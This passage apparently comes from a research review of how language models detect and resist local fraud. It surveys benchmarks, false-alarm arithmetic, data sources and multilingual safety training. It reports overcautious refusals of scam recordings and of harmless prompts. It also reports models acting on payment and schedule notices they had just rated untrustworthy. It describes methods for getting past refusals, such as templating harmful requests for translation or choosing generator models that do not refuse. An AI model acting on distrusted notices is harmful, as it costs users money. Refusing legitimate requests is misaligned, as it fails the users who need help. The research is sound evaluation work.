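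Topcuoglu and colleagues also gave the models a list of common warning signs. Similar tips had made people in Kenya reject more genuine messages, but GPT-4 Turbo labelled 57 percent of the legitimate messages as clean with the list, up from 11 percent without it. However, the share of unclear messages that it labelled as uncertain fell from 53 to 21 percent.

A security company ran two of the models on 59,991 messages of its own. Llama 3.1 70B labelled 60 percent correctly, almost the same as on the benchmark. BERT, a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on their own examples, fell from 59 to 39 percent. This is encouraging for unfamiliar frauds, because the general model's broad knowledge seems to have carried over to new messages better than the small model's specialised training did. But the new messages did not necessarily come from another country, so this benchmark doesn't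 test regional coverage either.

### A hundred Turkish phone calls

Eren, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Audio-Based Detection of Turkish Phone Call Scams*, come closer to a regional test. They collected 50 scam calls and 50 ordinary calls in Turkish from YouTube and gave them to seven models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. The themes of the scams included fake bank staff, stolen identity cards, government bills, insurance and prizes. Each model received every call as a recording, an automatic transcript and a transcript corrected by a fluent Turkish speaker.

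The models made hardly any mistakes with the transcripts, with an average F1 score of about 0.99 for both kinds, and scored 0.97 on the recordings. In this test, at least, neither the Turkish language nor Turkish institutions caused them difficulty.

The calls were probably easy to classify, however. The people who uploaded them had already identified the scams, so subtle ones are likely to be missing, and the models saw whole calls rather than just the opening minute. With only 50 scams in the sample, a model that caught every one could still miss about one in twenty in a larger sample. The study also has no matched English calls. It is some evidence against the third premise, because it shows that models can recognise familiar kinds of fraud in Turkish, but it does not show that they would recognise a fraud peculiar to Turkey.

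Most of the errors on recordings occurred because some models refused to process calls that contained swearing or themes such as extortion and police impersonation. In the Reddit study, OpenAI's service on Microsoft Azure similarly rejected 6,149 of the scam messages sent to GPT-5, or 3.5 percent, as inappropriate content. These safeguards against harmful content can keep a model from warning victims who need an answer more than most users do, such as someone who uploads a recording of a fake policeman threatening her with arrest.

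A model may also know about a local practice but fail to use that knowledge. In XL-SafetyBench, the ten-country benchmark, scores for cultural knowledge fell from 83.2 percent on direct questions to 49.9 percent on tasks that required the same knowledge without asking for it. A user who pastes in a message and asks whether to pay is giving the model the second kind of task, because it has to work out for itself that the answer depends on how Korean leases or Kenyan payments work.

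### English fraud and Chinese fraud

An early comparison between languages found better protection in English. In *Fraud-R1*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on fraud in English and Chinese. They extracted common strategies from 146 real cases and had DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, write 2,141 fraudulent messages. If a model asked for more details, it got a follow-up that made the story more credible, then one that added urgency, then one that appealed to the emotions. A model's score was the share of frauds it identified within the four rounds.

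Nearly all the models did better in English, and the gap was largest for Meta's Llama models. The exception was Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance. The comparison doesn't isolate language, though. One English message asks for part of a Social Security number and mentions a railway station in Atlanta, and a believable Chinese version would need different details.

Yang and colleagues also compared using a model as an assistant, which gave advice about the message, with having it role-play the message's target and decide what to do. The table shows results for four of the models on two of the five types of fraud.

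| Frauds resisted (%) | Impersonation, assistant | Impersonation, role-play | Fake job, assistant | Fake job, role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100.0 | 95.3 | 97.7 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96.7 | 90.7 | 83.7 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 96.3 | 77.0 | 76.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 84.7 | 54.0 | 85.7 | 0.7 |

GPT-4o identified about three quarters of the fake jobs when it advised a user and almost none when it played the applicant. The scoring may explain part of this drop, because a model counted as defeated if it kept asking for details through all four rounds, even though it is sensible for an applicant to ask questions about a job. But role-play also lowered every model's scores on the other types of fraud, and people who let a model apply for jobs or answer messages in their name give it much the same role as in these tests.

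The result for language has not held up well. In the dialogue study by Yuan and colleagues, eight models played scammers and targets in 18,648 simulated conversations of at most ten turns each, split equally among ten types of fraud. Two people checked how each conversation ended.

| Outcome | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|
| The scam succeeded | 4.1% | 5.4% |
| The target identified the scam | 37.9% | 32.6% |
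| Neither happened | 29.6% | 41.3% |
| The conversation broke down | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Scams succeeded slightly more often in English than in Chinese, the opposite of what *Fraud-R1* would suggest. Targets also identified them less often in English. Most of the breakdowns happened because a model's safeguards stopped the conversation. Excluding the breakdowns, scams succeeded in 6.8 percent of the English conversations and 5.7 percent of the Chinese ones. The gap in identification grows, to 41 percent in English against 53 percent in Chinese.

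Most of the difference in success between the two languages comes from a few models. Scams succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen-Max 8.8 percent of the time in Chinese and 16.5 percent in English, and against GLM-4.6, from another Chinese company, 3.6 and 8.3 percent of the time. The pattern was reversed for Llama 3.1 405B, at 11.6 percent in Chinese and 8.0 percent in English. Rates for the other five models differed by about one percentage point or less. The models with larger gaps seem to resist scams better in the language their developer has worked in most. This fits the results for Llama and Doubao in *Fraud-R1*, although older GLM models did better in English there.

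Five of the eight models came from Chinese companies, so the average would probably have been different with more American models. Yuan and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because those models refused from the first turn to play the scammer.

The scammer models' success rates and tactics also differed between the two languages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 9.8 percent of its attempts in Chinese and 14.5 percent in English, while Grok 4 succeeded in 3.7 percent in Chinese and 8.5 percent in English. Scammers put time pressure on the target in 78 percent of the English conversations that the researchers classified, compared with 51 percent of the Chinese ones. A target that gave in more often in English may therefore have faced a better scammer. Giving every target the same prepared messages would remove this problem, but the scammer could no longer adapt.

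The placeholders in these conversations, such as "[LINK_URL]" for a web address, may have made the scams easier to spot in both languages. Yang and colleagues replaced such placeholders in *Fraud-R1* because a model could learn to treat them as a sign of fraud. Yuan and colleagues warn against reading their success rates as estimates of how often real scams work.

Every message or conversation in both studies involves fraud, so neither can show whether a model is good at recognising fraud or simply treats everything as suspicious. By contrast, for *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025), Hasan, BusiReddyGari and colleagues translated 170 legitimate emails and 9 phishing emails from English into Bangla, Chinese and Hindi.

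| Legitimate emails labelled as phishing | English | Chinese | Hindi | Bangla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.4% | 17.1% | 24.7% | 30.6% |
| GPT-4o | 10.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 12.9% |
| Grok 3 | 24.1% | 44.7% | 41.2% | 44.1% |

No model missed more than one of the nine phishing emails in any language, but false alarms varied by language. Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly flagged 4 of the 170 legitimate emails in English and 52 in Bangla. A test containing only fraud would not have detected these false alarms and would have given the model a perfect score in Bangla.

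Translation may have caused some of these errors. One of the study's prompts includes an instruction to look for irregular grammar and style, which a machine translation of an American business email may well have. Emails written by Bangla speakers might produce fewer false alarms, or more if they mentioned practices the model's training hadn't covered. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones could behave quite differently.

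### Acting on a message the model distrusts

An assistant that can send payments and fill in forms may be defrauded without its user seeing the message. The fraud then deceives the model directly, as in the role-play tests, but the money lost belongs to someone else.

In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave five models simulated tools for payments, web forms, messages and calendars. They wrote 196 false notices, each paired with a genuine one from the same fictional organisation. Some of the false notices asked for passwords or payments, as familiar scams do, and others announced a new schedule, location or procedure. The model first rated a notice's credibility on a seven-point scale, and then the user asked it to do what the notice said.

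The models often acted on notices they had just rated as untrustworthy. Of the false notices they rated three or lower, Gemini 3.6 Flash acted on 27 percent and Qwen3-14B on 99 percent. The other three models fell in between. Squire found the same gap between recognition and action in models that played a dishonest seller.

Asking the models to rate the notices' credibility first made them more careful. Gemini acted on 29 percent of all the false notices when it had to rate them, compared with 48 percent when it did not. The higher figure is more realistic, because a user who asks an assistant to pay a bill is unlikely to ask for a credibility rating beforehand.

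A short warning about misinformation also helped, but at a cost. The table shows what happened when the models rated each notice first.

| Notices acted on | False, no warning | False, with warning | Genuine, no warning | Genuine, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% | 7% | 89% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% | 52% | 99% | 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 53% | 96% | 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% | 79% | 99% | 97% |
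| Qwen3-14B | 99% | 97% | 100% | 100% |

With the warning, Gemini acted on very few false notices but also failed to carry out more than half of the genuine ones. Most of the other models are small and fairly old, so their high rates are a poor guide to what a leading assistant would do today.

The experiment did not compare regions or languages, but its results suggest where local fraud would cause trouble. Gemini acted on none of the false requests for passwords and payments, but it acted on 48 percent of the false notices about schedules, places and procedures, which did not look like scams. It could not have known from those notices alone that they were false. An assistant in Nairobi would have the same problem if it received a text giving a new account for the rent. Reading the text more carefully wouldn't help, and the safe course would be to check with the caretaker before paying.

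Training helped more than the warning. Kanaan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to refuse 249 false notices and act on 249 genuine ones. They tested the models on 204 real attacks that were not in the training, about half of them phishing texts. Llama acted on 27 percent, against 97 percent for a copy trained only on genuine notices. Gemma's figures were 16 and 99 percent. This is evidence that safe behaviour can carry over from invented examples to real frauds.

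How far it carries over is less clear. When the researchers left out the credibility rating, the trained Llama acted on 71 percent of the attacks, and the result varied widely between training runs. Gemma also carried out only 84 percent of the genuine requests. The training and the test used the same tools, so the results do not show whether a model trained on bank transfers would be equally careful with mobile money.

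Translating an agent test can hide this kind of gap. According to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), translators who adapted Kenyan tasks for Hindi replaced M-PESA with Airtel Money, and some references to international bank account numbers with UPI, India's instant payment system. As with CultureGuard, changing names alone does not add frauds that depend on the local system.

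### When an honest message looks like fraud

Some lawful ways of handling money look enough like fraud that a cautious model could easily misjudge them. Examples include the savings clubs described earlier and hawala, a system for sending money abroad without a bank. Suppose a Somali nurse in Dubai wants to send $200 to her mother. She gives the cash to a broker, who contacts a partner in her mother's town. The partner pays the mother when she gives the right code, and the two brokers later settle what they owe each other.

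The mother knows hawala as the way her family has always sent money, but an outsider notices the cash, the secret code and the payment to someone who isn't the recipient, all of which appear in fraud warnings. The law also varies by country. Registered brokers can operate in the United Arab Emirates and Britain, while India prohibits hawala. A useful answer would tell the nurse how to check that a broker is registered where she lives. No published test seems to measure how often models mistake hawala or savings clubs for fraud.

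Some tests do count excessive caution about ordinary payments as a failure. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) asks models for help with spoofing Aadhaar checks or writing fake UPI alerts, which they should refuse. It also asks how to enrol for Aadhaar and what someone needs to register for UPI. Refusing to answer these questions mostly hurts older people, rural people and people new to digital services, who also most need plain advice about fraud.

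Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong most of the time when fraud is rare. The share of its warnings that are right is

P = fd / (fd + (1 − f)a)

where f is the share of messages that are fraudulent, d is the share of frauds the detector catches, and a is the share of legitimate messages that it flags by mistake.

Suppose a phone scans 10,000 messages, 100 of them fraudulent, and its detector catches 95 percent of the frauds but also flags 3 percent of the 9,900 legitimate messages. It would give 95 correct warnings and 297 false ones, so about one warning in four would be right.

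Suppose the false alarm rate is twice as high for one community, perhaps because its members write in another language or send money through hawala. They get 594 false alarms for the same 95 correct warnings, so only about one warning in seven is right. The detector catches as much fraud as before, but people who have learned that its warnings are usually wrong may well ignore the correct ones.

The table also covers the case where the model sees only the messages that users ask about. The assumed fraud rate for these messages is 50 percent, because 56 percent of the Reddit posts that Topcuoglu and colleagues labelled were scams.

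| For every 10,000 messages | Frauds caught | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans everything, 3% false alarms | 95 | 297 | 24% |
| Scans everything, 6% false alarms | 95 | 594 | 14% |
| Sees only what users ask about, 3% false alarms | 4,750 | 150 | 97% |
| Sees only what users ask about, 6% false alarms | 4,750 | 300 | 94% |

Doubling the false alarms hardly changes how much a user can trust a warning about a message she already suspected, but it matters much more for a system that scans every message. A chatbot and a phone's automatic filter could therefore need quite different thresholds even if they use the same model.

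The share of correct warnings can also hide unfair treatment. If the community in the example faced twice as much fraud as everyone else, about one in four warnings to its members would be correct, the same as for other users. An honest sender in that community would still be twice as likely to have a message flagged. An average over all users would hide the problem even more. If the community accounted for 5 percent of users and messages, the overall false alarm rate would rise only from 3 to 3.15 percent.

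Hasan and colleagues measured a gap much larger than a doubling. If 1 percent of emails were phishing, Claude Sonnet 4's error rates imply that about one in four of its warnings would be correct in English and one in thirty in Bangla. The detection rates behind these figures are rough because they are based on only nine phishing emails, but the result depends mainly on the false alarm rates.

### Warnings in India and Korea

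*Protecting vulnerable audiences is at the heart of AI Safety efforts* (Kotsovinos, 2025) describes systems that Google offers in India to detect fraud as it happens. One uses a small model on Pixel phones to detect signs of a scam during calls from unknown numbers. The audio does not leave the phone. The feature is off by default, so it protects only people who know to turn it on. As described, it covers phone calls, so it might catch the first call in a digital arrest but not the long video call that follows on another app.

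Google was testing another feature with the payment apps Google Pay, Navi and Paytm. If someone opens one of these apps while sharing their screen on a call with an unknown contact, the phone shows a warning and a button that ends the call. Because the feature detects this step in the fraud script without analysing the conversation, it should work equally well in Hindi, Odia or English. It can still raise a false alarm, for instance when a nephew with a new number is helping his aunt pay a bill.

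Google says that Google Pay shows more than a million warnings a week in India and that Play Protect has blocked over 115 million attempts to install risky apps. These figures don't measure how accurate the systems are. If one warning in four were right, as in the example above, more than 750,000 warnings a week would be false. Google did not publish an error rate, so the true share of false warnings could be much higher or lower.

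More measurements exist for a system that questions people after they report a fraud. *CASE* (Jaipuria, Gatto et al., 2025) describes a chatbot in Google Pay India that asks how the scammer made contact, what he promised and how the user realised something was wrong. A second model turns the conversation into a record with the type of scam and a short summary, which Google's reviewers and automatic systems can use against the scammer.

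On 3,000 real conversations, the second model agreed with human reviewers 83.8 percent of the time about whether the user had been scammed, and 75.1 percent of the time about the type of scam. Jaipuria and colleagues expect the extra information to increase the share of scams that Google detects by 21 percent. They projected this figure from a partial launch, but elsewhere they describe it as an increase in the number of actions taken against scams. Some of the added actions could be mistakes, and the paper does not report how many honest accounts the system affected.

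The method suits local fraud because the chatbot only has to ask what happened, not recognise the script in advance. The list of scam types is less flexible because it uses categories such as fake loans, fake jobs and fake advertisements. A new kind of fraud might show up only in the written summaries, where somebody would have to notice it.

The Korean counter-scam system is meant to cover every stage of a fraud. Kim and colleagues designed it with 37 people from general policing, criminal and cyber-fraud investigation, and policy analysis. One part warns people about suspicious calls and texts. Another summarises a victim's emergency call and picks out the account number so the bank can freeze the money. A third helps detectives connect cases that share a phone number or a false name.

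Kim and colleagues trained small models on Korean police data and compared them with commercial ones on the nine tasks. The small models beat the average of GPT-4o and Gemini by about 10 percent. They also picked out details such as false names, malicious links and account numbers more accurately, with an F1 score 0.24 higher. Like the Taiwanese classifier described earlier, they had the advantage of training on the same kinds of material as the test. The comparison therefore shows that local data help with these tasks, but not how well the commercial models would have done with the same training.

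These test results do not show whether the system would reduce losses if the police and banks adopted it. The small models still had trouble with legal analysis and with summarising long emergency calls. A poor summary could cost the victim money, because the bank has to freeze the account before the offender empties it.

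## Collecting and training on representative fraud data

The Korean counter-scam models were trained on a large collection of real cases, which few developers in other countries have. Anyone who wants to test or train a model on fraud in those countries must first find out what offenders there say and do. Every source of that information misses some of the victims, some of the offenders or part of the script.

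### Where real scripts come from

The table compares six sources. The estimates of how quickly each one dates are rough.

| Source | What it records well | Whom or what it leaves out | How quickly it dates | Privacy and legal limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police bulletins | Usual steps and warning signs | New frauds, rare frauds, the offender's exact words | Months | Few, since police write them for the public |
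| Police recordings and case notes | Exact words, account numbers | Victims who never went to the police | Months | Victims' voices and bank details |
| Court files | Preparation, roles, the route of the money | Offenders nobody caught, including most who work abroad | Years | Sealed records, names of victims and witnesses |
| Victim reports | First contact to payment | People who felt ashamed or never noticed the fraud | Days online, months in a survey | Consent, other people's details in screenshots |
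| Interviews with scam workers | Training, targets, division of labour | Lone offenders, workers who cannot leave | A year or more | Danger to interviewees, self-incrimination |
| Decoy accounts | Every message in order | Frauds that need a real payment, visit or contract | Weeks | Ethics review, platform rules, deception |

Court files are the slowest source. Singapore's insurance services scam rose and faded within about a year, so a dataset built from court verdicts might have included it only after it had nearly disappeared. But court files are one of the few ways to learn how scammers prepare, which victims never see.

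Victims can report a fraud much sooner, but they tell the story knowing how it ended. Someone who lost her savings to a fake policeman may remember the threat of arrest and forget the dull questions before it. Screenshots solve this problem for text messages, but most phone calls are not recorded. Researchers have also used videos by "scam baiters", who film themselves pretending to fall for a fraud, but these over-represent short frauds that make a good video.

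For the study of romance-and-investment scams mentioned earlier, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from compounds in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. Low-level workers, mostly survivors of trafficking, made up 115 of them, and the other 30 had roles such as team leader, smuggler or money launderer. They described things no scam victim could have known, including quotas, training courses and scripts that workers copied and pasted. One survivor had posed as a successful woman in the beauty industry because most men wouldn't ask many questions about that work.

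The interviewees came through charities, survivor networks and the researchers' own contacts, and had to be safe and well enough to talk. The sample therefore leaves out fraudsters who work alone and most people still trapped in a compound. Compounds also divide the work, which limits what each person knows. In one Myanmar operation, 87 percent of the staff found and befriended victims, then handed them to managers who took the money. A typical survivor can probably describe weeks of friendly chat much better than the final demand. To protect the interviewees, the researchers made no recordings and removed identifying details from their notes, so the interviews outline the script well but contain few of its exact lines.

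Researchers can record those lines with decoy accounts. *Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, October 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system in which a language model plays the victim. It runs social media accounts for 37 invented people, waits for scammers to write, and can keep a conversation going for weeks.

One of the invented people was Jason, a 53-year-old software engineer. A stranger on the social network Truth Social complimented him on his posts, claimed to be a Ukrainian beautician, and after five days asked to move to another messaging app. They talked on WhatsApp about meals, exercise and sleep. The scammer then sent a link to a bitcoin magazine and offered to teach Jason how to invest. On day 12 the scammer pressed him to install a trading app from outside the official store. The researchers ended the conversation after 28 days without installing the app.

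All 37 people supposedly live in large American cities. The system handles only scams that arrive as written messages, although it can interpret photos and send computer-generated selfies. It excludes scams that ask for something immediately, such as fake tax debts and lottery prizes. It would therefore miss the fake-police call and the Kenyan message about money sent by mistake. A Kenyan version would need local phone numbers, a mobile-money account and advice from someone who knows how a Kenyan would reply. No chatbot can act as a decoy for jeonse fraud, because the landlord wants a signed lease and a deposit. A decoy that never pays also can't record what happens after the first payment, when scammers invent fees for withdrawing the money, according to Gressel and colleagues.

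An ethics board reviewed the project, and people supervised the conversations. The researchers chose common names so that no decoy would match a real person. A harder problem is that many of the scammers are themselves victims. Gressel and colleagues describe workers whose bosses threaten them with violence for missing quotas, and a decoy that occupies one of them for a month could get him punished. Stopping as soon as the script is clear would reduce this risk, but the researchers would miss the later stages of the scam.

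### From a script to a test item

Before a script can be used as a test, someone has to turn it into requests for help, messages to classify or conversations to continue. The choice between single messages and whole conversations matters a good deal, because an item that contains only the scammer's "good morning" shows no sign of fraud. Even when Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three popular safety filters, from Meta, Google and OpenAI, the filters caught none of them. The researchers think this is mainly because such conversations look harmless.

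Translation is the cheapest way to make items for another country, but it adds no new types of fraud. Localisation also changes the details to suit the country. *CultureGuard* (Joshi, Paul and colleagues, 2025) automated localisation for eight languages. A model first sorts English safety examples into those tied to a culture and those that apply everywhere. A second model rewrites the first group, so that a request for a joke about Jews becomes, for India, a request for a joke about Sardars (Sikhs). Google Translate then translates all the examples, and further models discard those whose safety label seems to have changed.

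The sorting step could easily mislabel fraud requests. Joshi and colleagues count a question about how to rob a house as universal, and a request for a fake bank message would probably get the same label. The pipeline would then translate the request without adapting it. The researchers also acknowledge that the rewriting model sometimes returned a text unchanged or made only superficial changes. GPT-4o rated the adaptations 3.74 out of 5 on average. Lemofouet and colleagues say native speakers validated the data, but Joshi and colleagues say the method needs no human input and mention only a manual check of a small subset.

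Local experts can identify harms that are missing from the English list. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) started with questions from 155 experts in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, including health workers, bankers, lawyers and religious leaders. The experts had written 8,091 questions for a Google project described in *Amplify Initiative* (2025). The project chose topics that mattered in Africa, recruited people who knew those topics, and taught them to write questions likely to draw out a harmful answer.

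The 155 experts wrote the questions, but models wrote nearly everything that a tested model sees in the subset that Abdullahi and colleagues used. GPT-5 turned each question into five to eight rules for a good answer. Two other models wrote one conversation that followed the rules and one that broke them, and Google Translate produced the African-language versions. Four volunteers, each a native speaker of a different language, checked 20 items each.

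Machine translation also determined how many test items each language got. After the researchers removed poor translations, all 435 Swahili items remained, but only 98 of 388 in Igbo and 39 of 144 in Nyanja, a language of Malawi. The test therefore has the fewest items in some of the languages that models handle worst.

UbuntuGuard doesn't specifically test fraud. In the Google collection, 770 questions concern access to finance, but the themes are misinformation, stereotypes, hate speech, specialised advice and matters of public interest. Fraud does come up incidentally. One question is whether to become a pastor in Nigeria, since pastors are said to be rich, and the rules for answering it warn against "instant ordination" schemes. A foreign developer listing types of fraud probably wouldn't think of these schemes.

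Red-teamers rarely seem to ask such experts for help. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, all with a background in computer science. None had worked with experts outside computer science specifically for red-teaming, although a few had done so on other projects. One participant built a collection of prompts about stigmas and kept only those that looked reasonable to his team and to people living in the United States. The interviewers found participants through public datasets and research code. Fifteen were doctoral students and only three worked in industry, so large companies may consult experts more often.

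Suitable experts exist. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026) reports on workshops in Asia, Europe and North America with specialists in five fields, including scams. The Korean counter-scam project also drew on police officers and policy analysts.

Another method starts from claims that local journalists have already checked. *Anecdoctoring* (Cuevas, Dash and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,815 fact-checks from the United States and India, in English, Spanish and Hindi, and grouped them into 501 false narratives. For each narrative, one model mapped the people, places and events involved, and another model used the map to write a request for disinformation. A team member who knew the language and the country reviewed each request. Several models complied with more than 80 percent of the requests in every combination of language and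 country.

When the researchers grouped all the claims together, most groups still came mainly from one country and language, even though both countries had claims in English. This supports treating country and language separately, at least for disinformation. The method could probably work for fraud too, since fact-checkers also write about scams, and the case of the Taiwanese civil servant who handed over his gold came from a fact-checking organisation. However, the method can only find claims that fact-checkers have covered, and the American set had 2,633 claims in English but only 646 in Spanish. The method also discards claims that fit no group, and a new fraud may well look like an isolated case at first.

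*How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) uses templates to translate harmful requests and adapt them to local settings. A model replaces the words that make a request harmful with labelled gaps, then translates the remaining text. Models often refuse to translate a harmful request, but they will translate it with those words removed. Another pass fills the gaps with harmful terms, harmless terms or local names. In one German example, a generic request to get football fans to harass a referee became a call for a real far-right movement to harass naturalised citizens.

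The local names come from a "cultural card" that a model writes for each language. The cards list groups, organisations, historical events, public figures and similar items, so they suit prompts about extremism and discrimination better than prompts about fraud. The Swahili card had only 19 entries, and five of them accounted for 77 percent of the local names in the Swahili prompts in the larger of the study's two collections. A card for fraud would need to list banks, payment systems, common contracts and the things that real institutions never ask for. Even with such a card, a filled template would keep the steps of the original fraud.

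*AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order for ten African languages. A model first generates a situation set in a particular country, and three native speakers from that country judge whether it is plausible and culturally authentic. The model then writes two harmful and two harmless prompts for the same situation. This method can produce harmful prompts with no English original, as long as the model has enough information about the country to generate them.

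That condition is hard to meet when developers also have to choose a model that will write harmful text. Azime and colleagues chose Grok 3 after other models lacked recent information about the countries or refused sensitive topics. Joshi and colleagues chose Mixtral partly because it did not refuse. Lochstampfor and Roy (2026), in *A Synthetic Conversational Smishing Dataset for Social Engineering Detection*, wanted to generate scam conversations with older victims, and switched to a small Qwen model after Claude would not play the scammer properly. Their 3,201 conversations are all in English and cover eight types of fraud chosen from American complaint data. An audit changed the recorded outcome in 49.8 percent of the conversations. Invented conversations can add variety to a documented script, but they are not evidence of what offenders in a particular country say.

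### A sampling plan

Suppose a tester wants to know how well chatbots recognise fraud in Singapore and has access to police records, victim reports and a few local experts. A reasonable plan would have seven steps.

1. Divide the frauds by type, language and channel. Eleven types, the four official languages and three channels (phone calls, messaging apps and social media) give 132 combinations. Ten items for each would make 1,320 in all, or 120 per type, 330 per language and 440 per channel. The tester should leave a combination empty if the fraud doesn't occur in that form, rather than invent it.

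2. Apply weights to the results instead of collecting more items for the common frauds. Equal numbers make it possible to see failures on rare types, and the police figures can then turn the results into two overall scores. For example, a model might recognise 60 percent of e-commerce scams and 95 percent of everything else. Its score would be 87 percent when weighted by cases but 94 percent when weighted by losses, because e-commerce scams are common and cheap.

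3. Pair each local fraud with a matched Western one, in both languages, as described earlier. People who know each country should rate the pairs for seriousness and subtlety, and the tester should drop uneven ones before running any model. Otherwise it is tempting to explain away an awkward result by calling the pair a bad match.

4. Add lawful lookalikes. The best ones differ from the fraud only in the fact that matters. In a Korean test, this could be the same lease, flat and deposit, with an earlier mortgage in the property register in one version and none in the other. A model that reacts to the size of the deposit would give the same answer to both.

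5. Hold back some items from training, and divide them by fraud rather than by wording. Neuwinger and colleagues keep every version of a test request out of the training data, and Azime and colleagues do the same with whole situations. A tester interested in regional coverage could also hold back an entire type of fraud, to see whether training on the others helps with it.

6. Refresh the test every six months, when the police publish new figures. Keeping half of the items unchanged would allow comparisons between models over time, while the other half follows new frauds. Each item needs a date and a note of any rule it relies on. The planned change to the day when a Korean tenant's protection begins, for instance, would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

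7. Control who gets the scripts. Neuwinger and colleagues released all their harmful prompts to anyone who accepts a content warning, which is defensible because the originals were already public. A working local fraud script is more sensitive. The tester could publish the categories, the lawful messages, a few examples and the scores, give the scripts to developers after checking who they are, and run the held-back items on its own computers. Realistic invented names and account numbers should replace the real ones, since a visible placeholder can give the fraud away.

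### How many items a test needs

A common rule of thumb gives the number of items needed in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/d²

Here p is the average failure rate of the two groups and d is the gap the tester wants to detect. The 16 comes from the conventional choice of a 5 percent risk of finding a gap when none exists and an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of size d.

| Gap to detect | Items per group, average failure rate 50% | Items per group, average failure rate 10% |
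|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 400 | 144 |
| 5 points | 1,600 | 576 |
| 1.1 points | about 33,000 | about 12,000 |

The last row uses the gap that XL-SafetyBench, the ten-country benchmark, found between country-specific and shared harms. The benchmark had 750 original requests of each kind. If each request counted once, a comparison for a single model could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points when the failure rate is near 50 percent. The benchmark's extra versions and models make its average more precise, but a comparison for any one model could still miss a gap of a few points.

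In the Singapore plan, the 120 items per type are enough to detect a gap of about 18 points between two types, so a smaller difference between job scams and loan scams, for example, would not mean much. The 330 items per language could detect a gap of about 11 points between two languages.

Matched pairs need fewer items. The number of pairs needed is roughly 8q/d², where q is the share of pairs in which the model fails on one fraud but not the other, and d is the gap to be detected. If q is 20 percent, about 160 pairs can detect a 10-point gap. The 50 pairs of Korean and American frauds suggested earlier could detect only a large gap, about 20 points if q were 25 percent. A tester without matched pairs would need about 800 items in each of the four cells to detect a 10-point effect when testing whether language and local detail together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects.

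Lawful messages need their own sample size calculation because false alarms are usually rarer than missed frauds. Distinguishing a 3 percent false alarm rate from a 6 percent rate takes about 760 lawful messages per group. A tester who collected 400 frauds but only 50 lawful messages could easily miss a doubling of the false alarm rate.

Using templates to reword the same request adds less toward these numbers than writing new requests, because a model that refuses one version will often refuse the rest. Neuwinger and colleagues produce up to 15 harmful versions of each request in each language. If m is the number of versions per request and r is the correlation between their results, N items are equivalent to only N/(1 + (m − 1)r) independent ones. With 100 requests, 15 versions of each and a correlation of 0.5, the 1,500 items are equivalent to about 190. The extra versions still help find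 weak spots. In the template study, trying only one version of each template missed about half of the templates that could make a model fail.

### Sixty languages from 200 requests

Training on locally relevant harms dates back to at least 2024, when the Aya project, run by the research arm of the AI company Cohere, had native speakers of eight languages write harmful prompts and label each as globally or locally harmful. That distinction is still useful, but the prompts have become too easy as a test. Neuwinger and colleagues tried them on four small chat models, which gave unsafe answers to between 0.5 and 2.1 percent of them even before extra training.

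Their own October 2026 study is much larger. They turned 200 requests from HarmBench into 216,486 test prompts in 60 languages. They also turned 2,500 requests from WildGuardMix, another English collection, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They set aside the prompts from 2,000 of these requests for training and the rest for testing.

The table shows how often some leading open models gave unsafe answers to the HarmBench prompts, and how often they refused harmless versions.

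| Model | Original English | Translated | With local names | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |

English results poorly predicted results in the other languages. Olmo looked perfectly safe in English but was the least safe of these models after translation, while Llama was the least safe in English. Local names made most models safer, as Korean settings did in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, but made Apertus-8B less safe.

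Local and generic names often led to failures on different requests, even when the rest of the wording was the same. Of the requests that failed with at least one kind of name, fewer than half failed with both. Neuwinger and colleagues take this as evidence that localised data reveal failures that translation misses. However, some of those failures may have little to do with the country, because trying another generic name also reveals new failures.

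The researchers then trained several small models in two stages. The models first learned from refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones, mixed with ordinary instructions. In the second stage, preference training, each model produced its own answers and learned to favour the better one in each pair. The next table gives results for four chat models on the HarmBench prompts and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

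| Model and measure | Before | After first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B, unsafe answers | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% |
| Apertus-8B, harmless prompts refused | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-8B, mathematics | 63.3% | 50.3% | 51.4% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, unsafe answers | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, harmless prompts refused | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B, mathematics | 80.2% | 72.8% | 72.4% |
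| Olmo-3-7B, unsafe answers | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% |
| Olmo-3-7B, harmless prompts refused | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
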